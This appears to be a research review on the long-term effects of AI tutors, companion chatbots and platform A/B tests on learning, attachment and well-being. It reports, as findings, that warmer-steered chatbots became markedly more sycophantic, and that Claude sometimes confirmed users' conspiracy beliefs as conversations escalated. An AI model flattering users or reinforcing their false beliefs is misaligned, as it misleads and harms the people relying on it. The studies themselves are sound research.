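Screen recordings showed that participants used the assistant in very different ways. Four had it write everything; they finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors; they took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Four others repeatedly asked it to find and fix their mistakes; they were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and scored the lowest, at 24%. These groups are tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant, so perhaps the curious ones would have learned more anyway. The Turkish study is stronger evidence on this point because the researchers decided which classes got hints and which could get answers.

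In both experiments people failed to learn something new, but neither measured the loss of existing skills, which some dosimetrists reported and the colonoscopy studies disagree about. Caosun and Aral's model uses a single rate for learning and forgetting, so in the model evidence about one is evidence about the other, but a developer who skips the manual for Trio may still remember her Python. Tools also commonly have no lasting effect on skill. In an experiment by Wiles and colleagues that Shen and Tamkin summarise, AI helped consultants without technical training do data science, but they lost this ability when they lost access. The tool worked as an "exoskeleton" that left their own skills unchanged.

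### Tutors that hold back the answer

GPT Tutor prevented the harm but did not raise exam scores. A tutor with a similar approach did better in Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 junior secondary classrooms. Half the classrooms, chosen at random, used the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini in about half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs at a shared device, and the teacher introduced each lesson and led a discussion afterwards. On a test that an outside firm designed and ran, the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 standard deviations higher, roughly the difference between the 50th and 60th percentiles. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few classrooms, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49.

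The transcripts suggest that students were still doing the work. They sought direct answers in only 5% of conversations, and Gemini gave a direct solution in about 2% of its messages. The comparison was also more favourable to AI than the one in Turkey, because the control classes in Sierra Leone had ordinary lessons, in a country short of qualified teachers, while those in Turkey practised the same problems from their books. Some of the gain may therefore come from the devices and the structured lesson plan, which Google and Fab AI regard as essential parts of the intervention.

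Stronger students benefited more. Each standard deviation of starting ability added 0.195 to the effect, so a student one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 and a student one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. Over several terms, this could widen the gap between stronger and weaker students even as the class average improved. The result is similar to an assumption in Wu and colleagues' welfare model, that better-off people gain more from help. The trial provides no evidence for the model's other assumption, that people who go without help fall back.

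How long the gain lasts is unknown. Lessons ended on 5 December 2025, and the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists data collection as complete by 10 December.

A much longer trial in Tennessee, reported in Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026), followed 18 middle schools for two school years. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend their daily remedial mathematics sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo available in a chat window. Khanmigo responds with guiding questions instead of answers. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and software, without an AI tutor. Students in the chosen grades gained 1.3 national percentile ranks per term on the district's benchmark test, or about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year. In the second year, when they practised more, they gained about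 0.08 standard deviations.

The positive effect grew in the second year, which is some evidence against drift but weak evidence about AI, because students hardly used the tutor. The median student sent Khanmigo no messages on two-thirds of practice days and used it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Studies of Khan Academy without the tutor imply a similar gain per hour of practice. The trial is therefore evidence for structured practice, at about $15 per student per year, but does not show what two years of heavy AI use would do.

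Other tutor trials have found larger gains over shorter periods. Oreopoulos and Low review several, including one in which Harvard undergraduates learned roughly twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a well-taught physics class, as measured by a test immediately afterwards. In their own small experiment in one class, AI help improved students' accuracy on the next question. On a short test a week later, which is a long delay by the standards of this literature, the effect was positive but small and imprecisely estimated.

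The school trials qualify the assumption in the formal models. AI displaces learning when it gives answers to people who are supposed to work them out themselves, and a fairly simple change to its instructions can prevent that. The trials don't show whether people would choose the restricted version on their own, because in each one a school or a researcher chose it for them.

### A chatbot with a warmth dial

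Attachment is harder to test than mathematics because it may be good or bad for the person who feels it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure that something gives, and "wanting", the desire to seek it out again. The two normally go together, but people sometimes come to want a thing more while enjoying it less.

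The researchers varied a chatbot's warmth in measured steps using a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, as it processed a conversation. They fitted the vector using thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and personal and the other distant. They then adjusted the warmth by multiplying the vector by a number, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = +1$ the model joked, expressed emotions and talked about experiences of its own. At $\lambda = -1$ it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. In a preliminary study, 297 people perceived more warmth as $\lambda$ rose and found the replies almost equally coherent across settings. In simulated conversations, asking a strongly steered model to change its manner had very little effect, so participants could not easily change the level of warmth they had been assigned.

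Turning the dial up also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter the user. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trials used a narrower range, from −1 to +1, but some of the effects may still be reactions to flattery.

For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to match the census on age, gender and race. Each person signed up to talk to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also chose at random whether each person discussed emotional and personal topics or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had only one session with the model and answered another survey about a month later.

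The design separates liking from wanting by measuring them with different questions at different times. Participants rated how engaging and likeable the model was after every conversation. Once a week, they reported how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. At the end of the month, they reported how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future, and could leave immediately or stay without extra pay to say goodbye to the model. With a single rating at the end of the study, someone who enjoyed the model less but missed it more could have looked like someone whose opinion had not changed.

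After the first session, people rated the warm models (those with $\lambda$ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Helpfulness ratings showed no difference at any stage, so people had not simply grown tired of the study and started rating everything lower.

Signs of wanting increased, with separation distress rising in every group by about 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster for people with warmer models. Over the month, it averaged 6 points higher with the warm models. The intention to seek AI companionship was 5.8 points higher after a month with a warm model, whereas a single session had no detectable effect on it a month later. People's feeling that the model understood them declined in all groups, and faster with warm models. Kirk and colleagues consider this combination a warning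 sign, because in a healthy friendship attachment and understanding deepen together.

The evidence for growing attachment is weaker than the evidence for fading appeal. Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model, so it may reflect the end of the study more than a steady build-up. The extra rise for warmer models was barely statistically significant. In the goodbye test, 44% of people stayed to say goodbye, but warm models as a group did not prompt significantly more goodbyes than cold ones. Based on individual trends, 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. By the study's estimate, one additional person falls into this group for every 23 who use a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if they also talk about their feelings with it.

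Warmth made no measurable difference to mental health. After four weeks, emotional health (a combined score from questionnaires about depression, anxiety and well-being) was the same with warm and cold models, give or take 0.05 standard deviations, and social health was statistically indistinguishable. People felt slightly better straight after a conversation with a warm model, but this effect shrank over the month. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large average benefit or harm.

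A one-session test would have ranked the warm models clearly first. After a month they still ranked first on engagement, but by a much smaller margin. No models did better than the others on helpfulness or mental health, and users of the cold models had the least separation distress. Training from human preferences generally relies on judgements made early, when the warm models look best. A moderate setting, $\lambda = 0.5$, was the most appealing and also produced the most attachment. The researchers placed the median model released in 2025 at about 0.28 on the same scale.

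### Companions, word games and a well-being app

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to warmer or colder chatbots, so their main comparison cannot show whether either is better than no chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) instead asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. At the end, the two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or the reported effect on their relationships.

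One measure changed temporarily. On days 7 and 14, the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company, support and someone to talk to, but by day 21 the difference had gone. A two-week trial would have found that companion chatbots increase people's need for contact, which readers could have seen as either encouraging or alarming.

Guingrich and Graziano also followed up with participants four weeks after the study, which few trials do. Of those who replied, 22% of the Replika group had kept using the app at all, against 62% of the Wordle group. This may not contradict the growing attachment found in the British trial, because Kirk and colleagues recorded intentions at the end of the month, whereas Guingrich and Graziano asked about subsequent behaviour. People can also easily tell a researcher that they might use a companion again without doing so. However, Wordle is a demanding comparison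 for habit formation, and a product can hook a small minority of users even if most people drop it.

Guingrich and Graziano summarise two further trials, which add to the uncertainty. Fang and colleagues had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but every group used ChatGPT, so these changes might have happened anyway. People who chose to spend longer with it were lonelier and more dependent, but their heavier use could be either a cause or a result of this. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, people encouraged to use chatbots for emotional support grew more attached to them but not more dependent, and came to enjoy other people's company more.

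The clearest benefit comes from an app designed to direct its users back to other people. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three US institutions to use the app, Flourish, or join a waiting list. Flourish has an AI coach that suggests activities such as complimenting someone. Its users had more positive feelings than the waiting-list group, by 0.23 standard deviations at week four and 0.33 at week six. Their loneliness also fell faster, and their sense of belonging improved. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change measurably.

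The effects grew over six weeks, whereas a novelty effect would normally fade. But students on the waiting list knew they were missing something, and those with the app may have felt better for having any support at all. Several of the effects were small and only just significant. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it. Students still had the app at the last survey, so the trial doesn't show whether the improvement lasts after they stop using it.

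### Fading gains and growing harms

| Study | Time with the AI | Last measurement | Early or assisted result | Late or unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Four 90-minute sessions | Same session | Practice scores up 48% with plain chat, 127% with hints | Exam scores 17% lower with plain chat, no difference with hints |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Same sitting | No significant saving of time | Quiz score 4.15 points lower out of 27 |
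| Google and Fab AI | Eight weeks | Within days | Not a measured outcome | Test score 0.258 standard deviations higher |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Two school years | While the programme ran | Little use of the tutor | 0.06 standard deviations a year, 0.08 in the second |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Final session | Warm models 11 points more engaging | 4 points more engaging, more separation distress, no health benefit |
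| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | Four weeks afterwards | Greater desire for company on days 7 and 14 | No social difference on day 21, less continued use than word games |
| Cachia and colleagues | Six weeks | Week six, app still in use | Positive feelings 0.23 standard deviations higher at week four | 0.33 standard deviations higher at week six |

Most of these trials ended too early to distinguish a fading gain from a growing harm. In the British trial, for example, the warm models' lead in engagement shrank by about 0.36 points per session. At that rate, the lead would disappear about eleven sessions after the trial stopped, but there is no particular reason to expect the rate to stay constant. About half of the narrowing came from the cold models, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. Users of the warm models lowered their ratings by only 0.17 points per session.

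In the same data, the comparison between topics comes closer to a sign reversal. At the first session, people who discussed emotional matters found the model 2.6 points more engaging than people who discussed policy did. This advantage shrank by 0.22 points a session, which implies that it disappeared at about session 13 and became a deficit of about 1.6 points by session 20. Kirk and colleagues do not report whether that deficit is statistically distinguishable from zero. After four weeks, the people who had discussed emotional matters were in slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. There was no such difference after the single-session trial.

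Whether that counts as harm depends on what people would otherwise have done. Compared with people who had only one session, those who talked about their feelings every day were no worse off, and those who debated policy were somewhat better off. The researchers therefore describe the emotional conversations as doing no direct damage but taking up time that would have been better spent on another kind of conversation. They had not randomly assigned people between the two trials, so this part of the comparison is less reliable. It's also unclear why debating policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health.

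Bastani and colleagues found a clear loss by the end of a single session, but did not show that it grew. Flourish and the Tennessee programme showed benefits that increased over time. So far, these trials provide good evidence for two parts of trajectory drift: a state that AI use changes, and an immediate benefit that hides the change. They have not followed anyone long enough to observe the whole sequence.

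A trial can distinguish a fading benefit from a growing harm only if it measures outcomes several times during use and at least once after use ends, each time with a comparison group. Guingrich and Graziano took both kinds of measurement, though their later survey covered only a few outcomes.

### Longer horizons, other people and newer models

Even a large trial with the right measurements could miss a slow decline. In the worked example of Caosun and Aral's model, a worker's unaided output falls by only 0.6% in the eight weeks after adoption. If output varies between workers with a standard deviation of 20%, that loss is 0.03 standard deviations. With about 1,800 people completing the month, Kirk and colleagues could estimate the effect on emotional health only to within 0.05 standard deviations. Yet in the model the same decline reaches 11% in seven years. A null result after eight weeks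 is therefore consistent with both a harmless tool and a seriously harmful one. It is still useful because it rules out rapid losses, which would leave the least time to respond.

Keeping a control group away from AI for years would also be difficult. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin stopped this by moving to another recruitment platform and watching recordings of participants' screens, which is feasible for an hour but would be very hard to do for years. When people in the control group use AI, the two groups become more alike and any effect looks smaller than it is.

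A trial that compares two versions of an AI system is easier to sustain because no participant has to go without AI. The comparisons of GPT Base with GPT Tutor and of warm models with cold ones are both of this kind. They can show which design is better but will miss any harm that both designs share. If daily conversation with any chatbot made people less patient with their friends, the warm and cold groups would both become less patient, and the trial would find no difference between them.

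Guingrich and Graziano asked users whether the chatbot had helped or harmed their relationships with family and friends, but did not ask the family or friends. People who found the chatbot more humanlike gave more positive answers, but their scores on a separate measure of social health had not changed. In the school trials, control and AI classes were in the same building. A student who learned a method from Gemini may have explained it to a friend in a control class, which would have made the tutor look less effective than it was. If many students stopped asking one another for help, students in the control classes would also have had fewer people to help them. Assigning whole schools to the AI or control group would deal with these effects, but would require many more schools.

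The tools also keep changing. Students in Sierra Leone used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks of the trial and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. In January 2026, during the second year in Tennessee, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically, and after the trial it redesigned the tutor again because so few students had sought it out. The GPT-4 system in the Turkish study got about half of its answers wrong, which current models would not do on school mathematics. Better answers would probably raise practice scores, but could lower exam scores further if pupils trusted them more. Shen and Tamkin expect better tools to reduce learning in programming too, because composing a question made their participants think about the task, and coding agents that need fewer questions would remove that benefit.

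A trial of one property of AI systems may stay relevant for longer than a trial of a single product. The model that Kirk and colleagues tested is already old and was far smaller than the leading systems of its time, but they can still score any new model for relationship-seeking and place it on the same scale. The score is useful only if people respond to relationship-seeking in a more capable model as they did in the weaker one, and another trial would have to check that.

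Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, notes that AI companies' records cover a great deal of ordinary use but show only what people produce with AI, whereas controlled studies test what people can do alone but only in narrow groups and settings. Fan proposes linking records of everyday use, with users' consent, to independent tests of ability, and randomly varying whether the AI supplies answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the user's own attempt. Such a study could continue for as long as people kept using the tool and taking the tests. The people most willing to do both for several years may not be typical, and those who rely on AI most might drop out first.

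## Long experiments on online platforms

The Tennessee trial followed students for two school years, but they hardly used the AI tutor. Social networks, search engines and streaming services have run randomised experiments that lasted a year or more, including one that lasted nine years. Some of these experiments involved millions of people. Most tested changes to feeds, search results and advertisements, so they can't show how chatbots affect their users, but they give some idea of how often an effect that looks good in a short test turns bad later, and which kinds of change make that more likely.

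### Launch tests and holdouts

In an A/B test, a platform assigns users at random to the current version of its product or a new one and compares what they do. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 of these tests a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, and some run more than 100,000. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that companies usually decide whether to launch a feature based on one or two weeks of clicks, views and quality scores. They add that teams also have goals that run for six to twelve months, and that companies measure progress by comparing users who get the new features with a holdout, a randomly chosen group who do not get them during that time.

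A holdout can withhold one change from users or all of them. If users lack a single feature but otherwise get the same product as everyone else, a difference that appears after a year must come from that feature. At least seven platforms have run single-feature tests for three months or more. Users in a platform-wide holdout get none of the changes, so the test measures the combined effect but can't show which changes caused it. Facebook's testing system includes such a group, which Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes as a clean control for the cumulative effect of many experiments.

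Engineers can learn more by ending the treatment and continuing to watch. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a 47-day test at Microsoft after which the two groups kept visiting at different rates for about three weeks, even though both now had the same product. In another case, a bug gave one group a very bad experience, and its members had not fully recovered three months later. Since nobody was still receiving the treatment, the remaining gap, $w(s_t, 0) - w(s^*_t, 0)$, came from a change in the users themselves. Kohavi and colleagues recommend reshuffling users to remove this gap because it contaminates the next experiment, but anyone studying trajectory drift would want to measure it.

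### How often an effect changes sign

The platform experts' view that sign reversals are rare came from a one-day workshop, and the largest public check on it comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 tests of personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 new versions. It compares the launch decision that Netflix would have made after 63 days with one based on a prediction from the first 14. In both cases, a version qualified for launch if it had a statistically significant positive effect. The decisions agreed about 95% of the time, and the 14-day rule would never have launched a version that was significantly harmful at 63 days.

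Most of the 95% agreement comes from versions that did not qualify at either date. The early rule found 65% of the versions that qualified at 63 days, and 79% of the versions it picked qualified at 63 days. These figures imply that only about one version in ten qualified, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the later decision about 90% of the time. The absence of harmful launches is better evidence, but the 63-day result is an average that includes the first 14 days. If a new version raised viewing by 1 unit a day for two weeks and then lowered it by 0.2 units a day, the total after 63 days would be $14 - 9.8 = 4.2$, and the version would count as a success even though it had lowered viewing for the last seven weeks.

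Kohavi and colleagues "could not find a single experiment" at Microsoft in which a novelty or primacy effect turned a significant result in one direction into a significant result in the other. A primacy effect is the temporary disadvantage of a new design while people get used to it. Sigerson and colleagues quote this finding without its last few words, which limit it to these two effects. The limit matters because Kohavi and colleagues also describe a conflict between early and late results that has a different cause. A bug made Bing's search results much worse, yet queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the advertisements looked better by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues expected such customers to go elsewhere eventually.

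Some apparent reversals are only noise. In one of Microsoft's examples, both groups in a test saw the same site, but the measured effect started out negative and climbed for four days, as if users were warming to a new feature.

In longer experiments, several platforms have kept a random group of users on a feed that mostly shows the newest posts first, instead of the posts they are most likely to click on. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spend less time on the platform and return less often, and that the difference lasts for months or years. Twitter started such a group in 2016, and Bandy and Lazovich reported in 2022 that its members viewed about 38% fewer posts a day. Ranking by predicted clicks therefore seems to increase use over the long run, whether or not it benefits users.

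### Reversals and their causes

According to Sigerson and colleagues, reversals are more common in tests that push a game's players harder to spend, in some pricing tests, and in tests that change the quality or relevance of what a platform shows people. The best-documented cases come from changes to quality and relevance.

In early 2011, Microsoft deliberately gave about half of 2.2 million Bing users an older and worse ranking algorithm for 47 days. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, found that these users at first started more search sessions than the control group, but the number began to fall after three days. The difference first became statistically significant almost two weeks into the experiment, when these users were starting fewer sessions than the control group.

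More detailed records suggest why. On the first day, users with worse results made over 2% more distinct queries per session, because they had to keep rephrasing. Song and colleagues then picked out about 5,000 people in each group who did not make a query chosen for badly degraded results until after the third week. Those who received the bad results made more queries than the control group for about a week, then fewer. Their number of sessions fell by 5% in the first few days and by 20% at the worst point. They apparently stopped trusting Bing with harder questions, since by day 40, 64% of their queries were simple ones, such as the name of a website they wanted to reach, compared with about 40% earlier.

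The researchers chose these people by what they searched for after the experiment began, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between the full groups. Across the full groups, the number of days on which people searched fell by only 0.3%. Session counts were misleading at first because people's extra effort looked like extra interest. A shorter test could also have revealed the harm, because the share of queries that led to a click and a stay of more than 30 seconds dropped as soon as the results got worse.

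In a similar experiment, Facebook took a random group of users and turned off some of the rules that push low-quality posts down their feeds. The rules against clickbait and "ad farms" made the most difference. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than users with the full set of rules. Cunningham and colleagues take the early result from an internal Facebook document and the later one from a 2023 account by Horwitz, and give no figure for the decline. They also describe the opposite change at YouTube, which lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group.

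*Ranking by engagement* (2023) offers an explanation that fits both cases. A click records how appealing an item looks before the user has read or watched it, and the most appealing items often disappoint. The platform gains the click immediately, but the disappointment builds up over many visits until people come back less. The state variable is what a user has learned to expect from the feed.

The Facebook result may also have another cause. If the company introduced new quality rules during those two years and withheld them from the same group, the difference between the two feeds would have grown. Part of the late decline would be a response to that larger difference rather than a delayed response to the original one. Sigerson and colleagues list this as a common problem, because companies often keep updating one side of a long experiment.

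For a year, Facebook's data scientists sent some users only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. In their account, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), visits fell at first, then gradually recovered and ended up higher than among people who received the usual number. The data scientists believe that with fewer interruptions, people slowly began to open the app more on their own. A notification can bring someone back within minutes, but habits take months to change. Pinterest's notification badge was a similar prompt, but its benefit shrank without ever turning negative, so the type of change alone is not enough to predict whether its effect will reverse.

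A simple formula shows how a reversal can hide behind an ordinary-looking decline. Suppose a change brings an immediate gain $g$ and a slow loss that eventually reaches $L$, with half of that loss arriving in the first $h$ months. The effect after $t$ months is

$$g - L\left(1 - 2^{-t/h}\right)$$

The effect changes sign only if $L$ is larger than $g$. Suppose, for illustration, that the initial gain is 0.4%, the eventual loss is 1% and the half-life is six months. The effect then crosses zero after about 4.4 months and approaches −0.6%. At two months it is still +0.19%, and an analyst could easily mistake the decline from +0.4% for a novelty effect wearing off.

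### Effects that keep growing

Effects change in size over time more often than they change in sign. Kohavi and colleagues found that significant effects, good or bad, grew more often than they faded. On social media, changes to ranking can take about a month to produce half of their effect on the number of daily users, according to the workshop's participants. If such an effect approaches its final size exponentially, a test would measure about 15% of it after one week and 28% after two.

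The music service Pandora provides the clearest example. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Pandora varied how many advertisements it played to listeners. Pandora divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups, and the highest group had more than twice as many advertisements as the lowest (Toulouse School of Economics seminar abstract, 2019). Everybody stayed in the same group for 21 months. The long-run response to advertising was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found.

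Pandora listeners evidently take a long time to change how much they use the service. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes another Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, while the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

An effect that grows over time can reverse a decision even if it never changes sign. Suppose extra advertisements bring in \$2 per listener, and a company estimates from a one-month test that reduced listening costs it \$1 per listener. The change appears to earn \$1 per listener, but if the cost eventually rises to \$3, the company loses \$1 per listener.

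Google's search advertising team studied a state variable of this kind. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, use the terms "ads blindness" and "sightedness" for lasting changes in people's tendency to interact with ads. These changes depend on the quality of the ads people have already seen or clicked, according to the team's paper *Focus on the Long-Term*. Users who see poor ads learn to ignore later ones. The findings led Google to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

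### What the base rate covers

The workshop's judgement is the best available estimate of how often effects reverse. It draws on many tests that companies never published, and the participants had little obvious reason to agree on a comforting answer, since several of them work on methods for correcting misleading short tests. But the estimate covers only business outcomes such as visits, viewing time and revenue, which can stay high even when a product is bad for its users. Cunningham and colleagues say that ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction, well-being or political polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect, so similar tests could not easily show how often effects on those outcomes reverse.

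Facebook's nine-year experiment, which kept advertisements out of the feeds of a random group of users, is unusual in measuring what the product was worth to its users. *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) reports on a study that used real incentives to measure how much 53,083 people, with and without advertisements, valued access to Facebook. The two groups' valuations did not differ significantly. Either the advertisements bothered people very little, or they had benefits that offset the annoyance, such as helping people discover products. This is good evidence against a large slow harm from one feature, at least among people who were still using Facebook. The sample could be missing people who had left because of the advertisements.

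The Netflix comparison also ends too early to rule out slower reversals. Facebook users with fewer quality rules were still more active after one month, and Pandora listeners' use took over a year to settle at a new level. Netflix tested only personalisation algorithms, so its figures may not apply to notifications, prices or advertising.

Teams ordinarily end tests before a late reversal in either direction could appear. They usually drop a change that does badly in its first two weeks, as Kohavi and colleagues advise, and they give a change that does well to everybody, which leaves no control group. Facebook's notification test continued through its early losses because the data scientists had a hunch that happier users would eventually visit more. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams tend to end tests with very large effects early, and that companies reserve long holdouts for their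 most important changes, so the experiments that run for a year are not a representative sample.

Published cases are biased the other way, towards reversals, and nobody knows which bias is larger. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce, and ask companies to catalogue how the effects of ordinary changes, as well as major ones, develop.

These experiments suggest that a similar problem may arise when a company changes a chatbot's underlying model or standing instructions. For some of these changes, the overall base rate of reversals is probably too low an estimate. For example, training a chatbot to be more agreeable is more like changing content quality, where platforms have already seen reversals, than like adding a button, because it appeals to users immediately and any harm from worse advice comes later.

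### Effects on everyone and effects in sum

Running a test on individual users for longer still misses effects that reach both the treatment and control groups, including other people's responses to a change on the platform. Suppose a social network tests a ranking algorithm that favours sensational headlines on 1% of its users. Publishers have little reason to rewrite their headlines for 1% of the audience, so the test measures how people react to existing headlines. If the network then launches the algorithm for 99% of users and keeps the other 1% on the old algorithm as a holdout, publishers will write more sensational headlines, and the holdout group will read them too.

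*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) makes a related case for studying news on Facebook over many years, because news organisations adapt, people's behaviour feeds back into the algorithm that influenced it, and the company often introduces changes gradually. The long experiments with newest-first feeds have a similar gap. Cunningham and colleagues note that they measured effects on viewers, but not on the people who produce posts or on the viewers' friends. *Ranking by engagement* suggests that Facebook lost many of its good creators to services such as YouTube and TikTok by letting copied posts spread. That is one observer's interpretation, but such a loss would leave every Facebook user with a poorer feed, including those in a control group.

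Testing changes separately can also miss their combined effect. Google ran about 12,000 experiments in 2009, and about 10% of them, or roughly 1,200, led to changes, according to a figure Kohavi and colleagues quote. If each change eventually made people return 0.005% less often, the combined loss would be about 6%. The Bing experiment needed 2.2 million users to detect a fall of about 0.3% in the number of days on which people searched. Detecting an effect 67 times smaller with the same confidence would take 67² times as many users, or about ten billion people.

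The baseline also changes over time, because each test compares a new version with the current product, including every change the company has already approved. If ten teams each add one daily notification in turn, the last test compares ten notifications with nine, and no test compares ten with none. People might tolerate any one of these notifications but turn them all off when they get ten a day.

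A platform-wide holdout can measure the combined effect if it lasts long enough and the company records the right outcome. Sigerson and colleagues explicitly exclude combined effects from their paper, so their finding that reversals are rare applies to individual changes. A series of changes could lower retention even if none of their effects reversed, because each loss was too small to detect.

Companies also cannot withhold every change for years. According to Meta's *Integrity holdouts*, the company now tests its enforcement by waiting up to seven days before acting on a small sample of posts that break its rules. It never delays action on severe violations such as child exploitation. The holdout consists of posts rather than people, and a week is too short to learn how seeing more of these posts would change anyone. An AI company would face the same difficulty in testing whether a safeguard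 prevents slow harm, because it would have to leave a random group of users without the safeguard for a year or more.

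## Observing deployed systems and whole societies over time

When researchers can't withhold an AI system from a random group, they can still observe what happens to the people who use it. Observation covers real use on a larger scale than any trial could, and it can start long after a product's launch. But researchers have to infer how users would have fared without the AI, and anything else that changed in the meantime can distort their estimate.

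### Rating 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for "situational disempowerment", which they define as a person having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acting in ways that do not fit their values.

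The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what somebody values, so they mainly rated the potential for each of these problems. Reality distortion potential is high when, for example, Claude confirms a user's belief that glitches and coincidences prove a conspiracy. Value judgement distortion potential is high when a user lets Claude decide whether a partner is a bad person. Action distortion potential is high when a user hands personal decisions to Claude, for instance by sending a romantic interest whatever message Claude writes.

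Language models rated the users' conversations, so strangers didn't have to read them. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "severe" when a person rated it "moderate" would still meet it.

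Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three severe kinds, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Small rating errors can greatly distort rates this low. If the rater wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating the figures as precise.

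Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use. This seems to support Anderson and colleagues' view that life advice needs more caution than productivity tasks. However, the result follows partly from the definitions. The researchers count a lost skill only if the person needs it to see reality accurately or to judge and act on their own values. They would not count a programmer who is forgetting how to debug, even if that loss is harmful in other ways.

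### Potential and outcomes

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had turned into harm. Users adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and took actions that did not fit their values in 0.018%. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted and then said the words did not sound like them. These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message a month later has little reason to tell the chatbot. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended, so they had no reason yet to regret them.

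Because of privacy restrictions, the researchers could not link conversations from the same user. If someone asked Claude every day for a year how to reply to a friend, each conversation might be rated "mild", and the data would show 365 mild conversations that could have come from 365 different people. Trajectory drift could look like this. The rating scale makes it harder to detect, because the "moderate" level of action distortion requires a user to delegate significant decisions regularly, and a single conversation can't show a habit spread across many short ones.

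Long conversations can show change over a short period. In most of the moderate or severe cases of reality distortion potential, the problem intensified as the conversation went on, with the user seeking agreement, Claude giving it, and the user then building a larger claim on it. Cases involving value judgements or actions usually stayed at the same level. Testing single replies would miss the escalation, but even a 200-message transcript covers only a small part of a person's year.

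### A rising trend and who supplied the data

To look further back, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps longer than ordinary ones. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise continued for several months, and Sharma and colleagues think a new model alone would have caused a more sudden jump.

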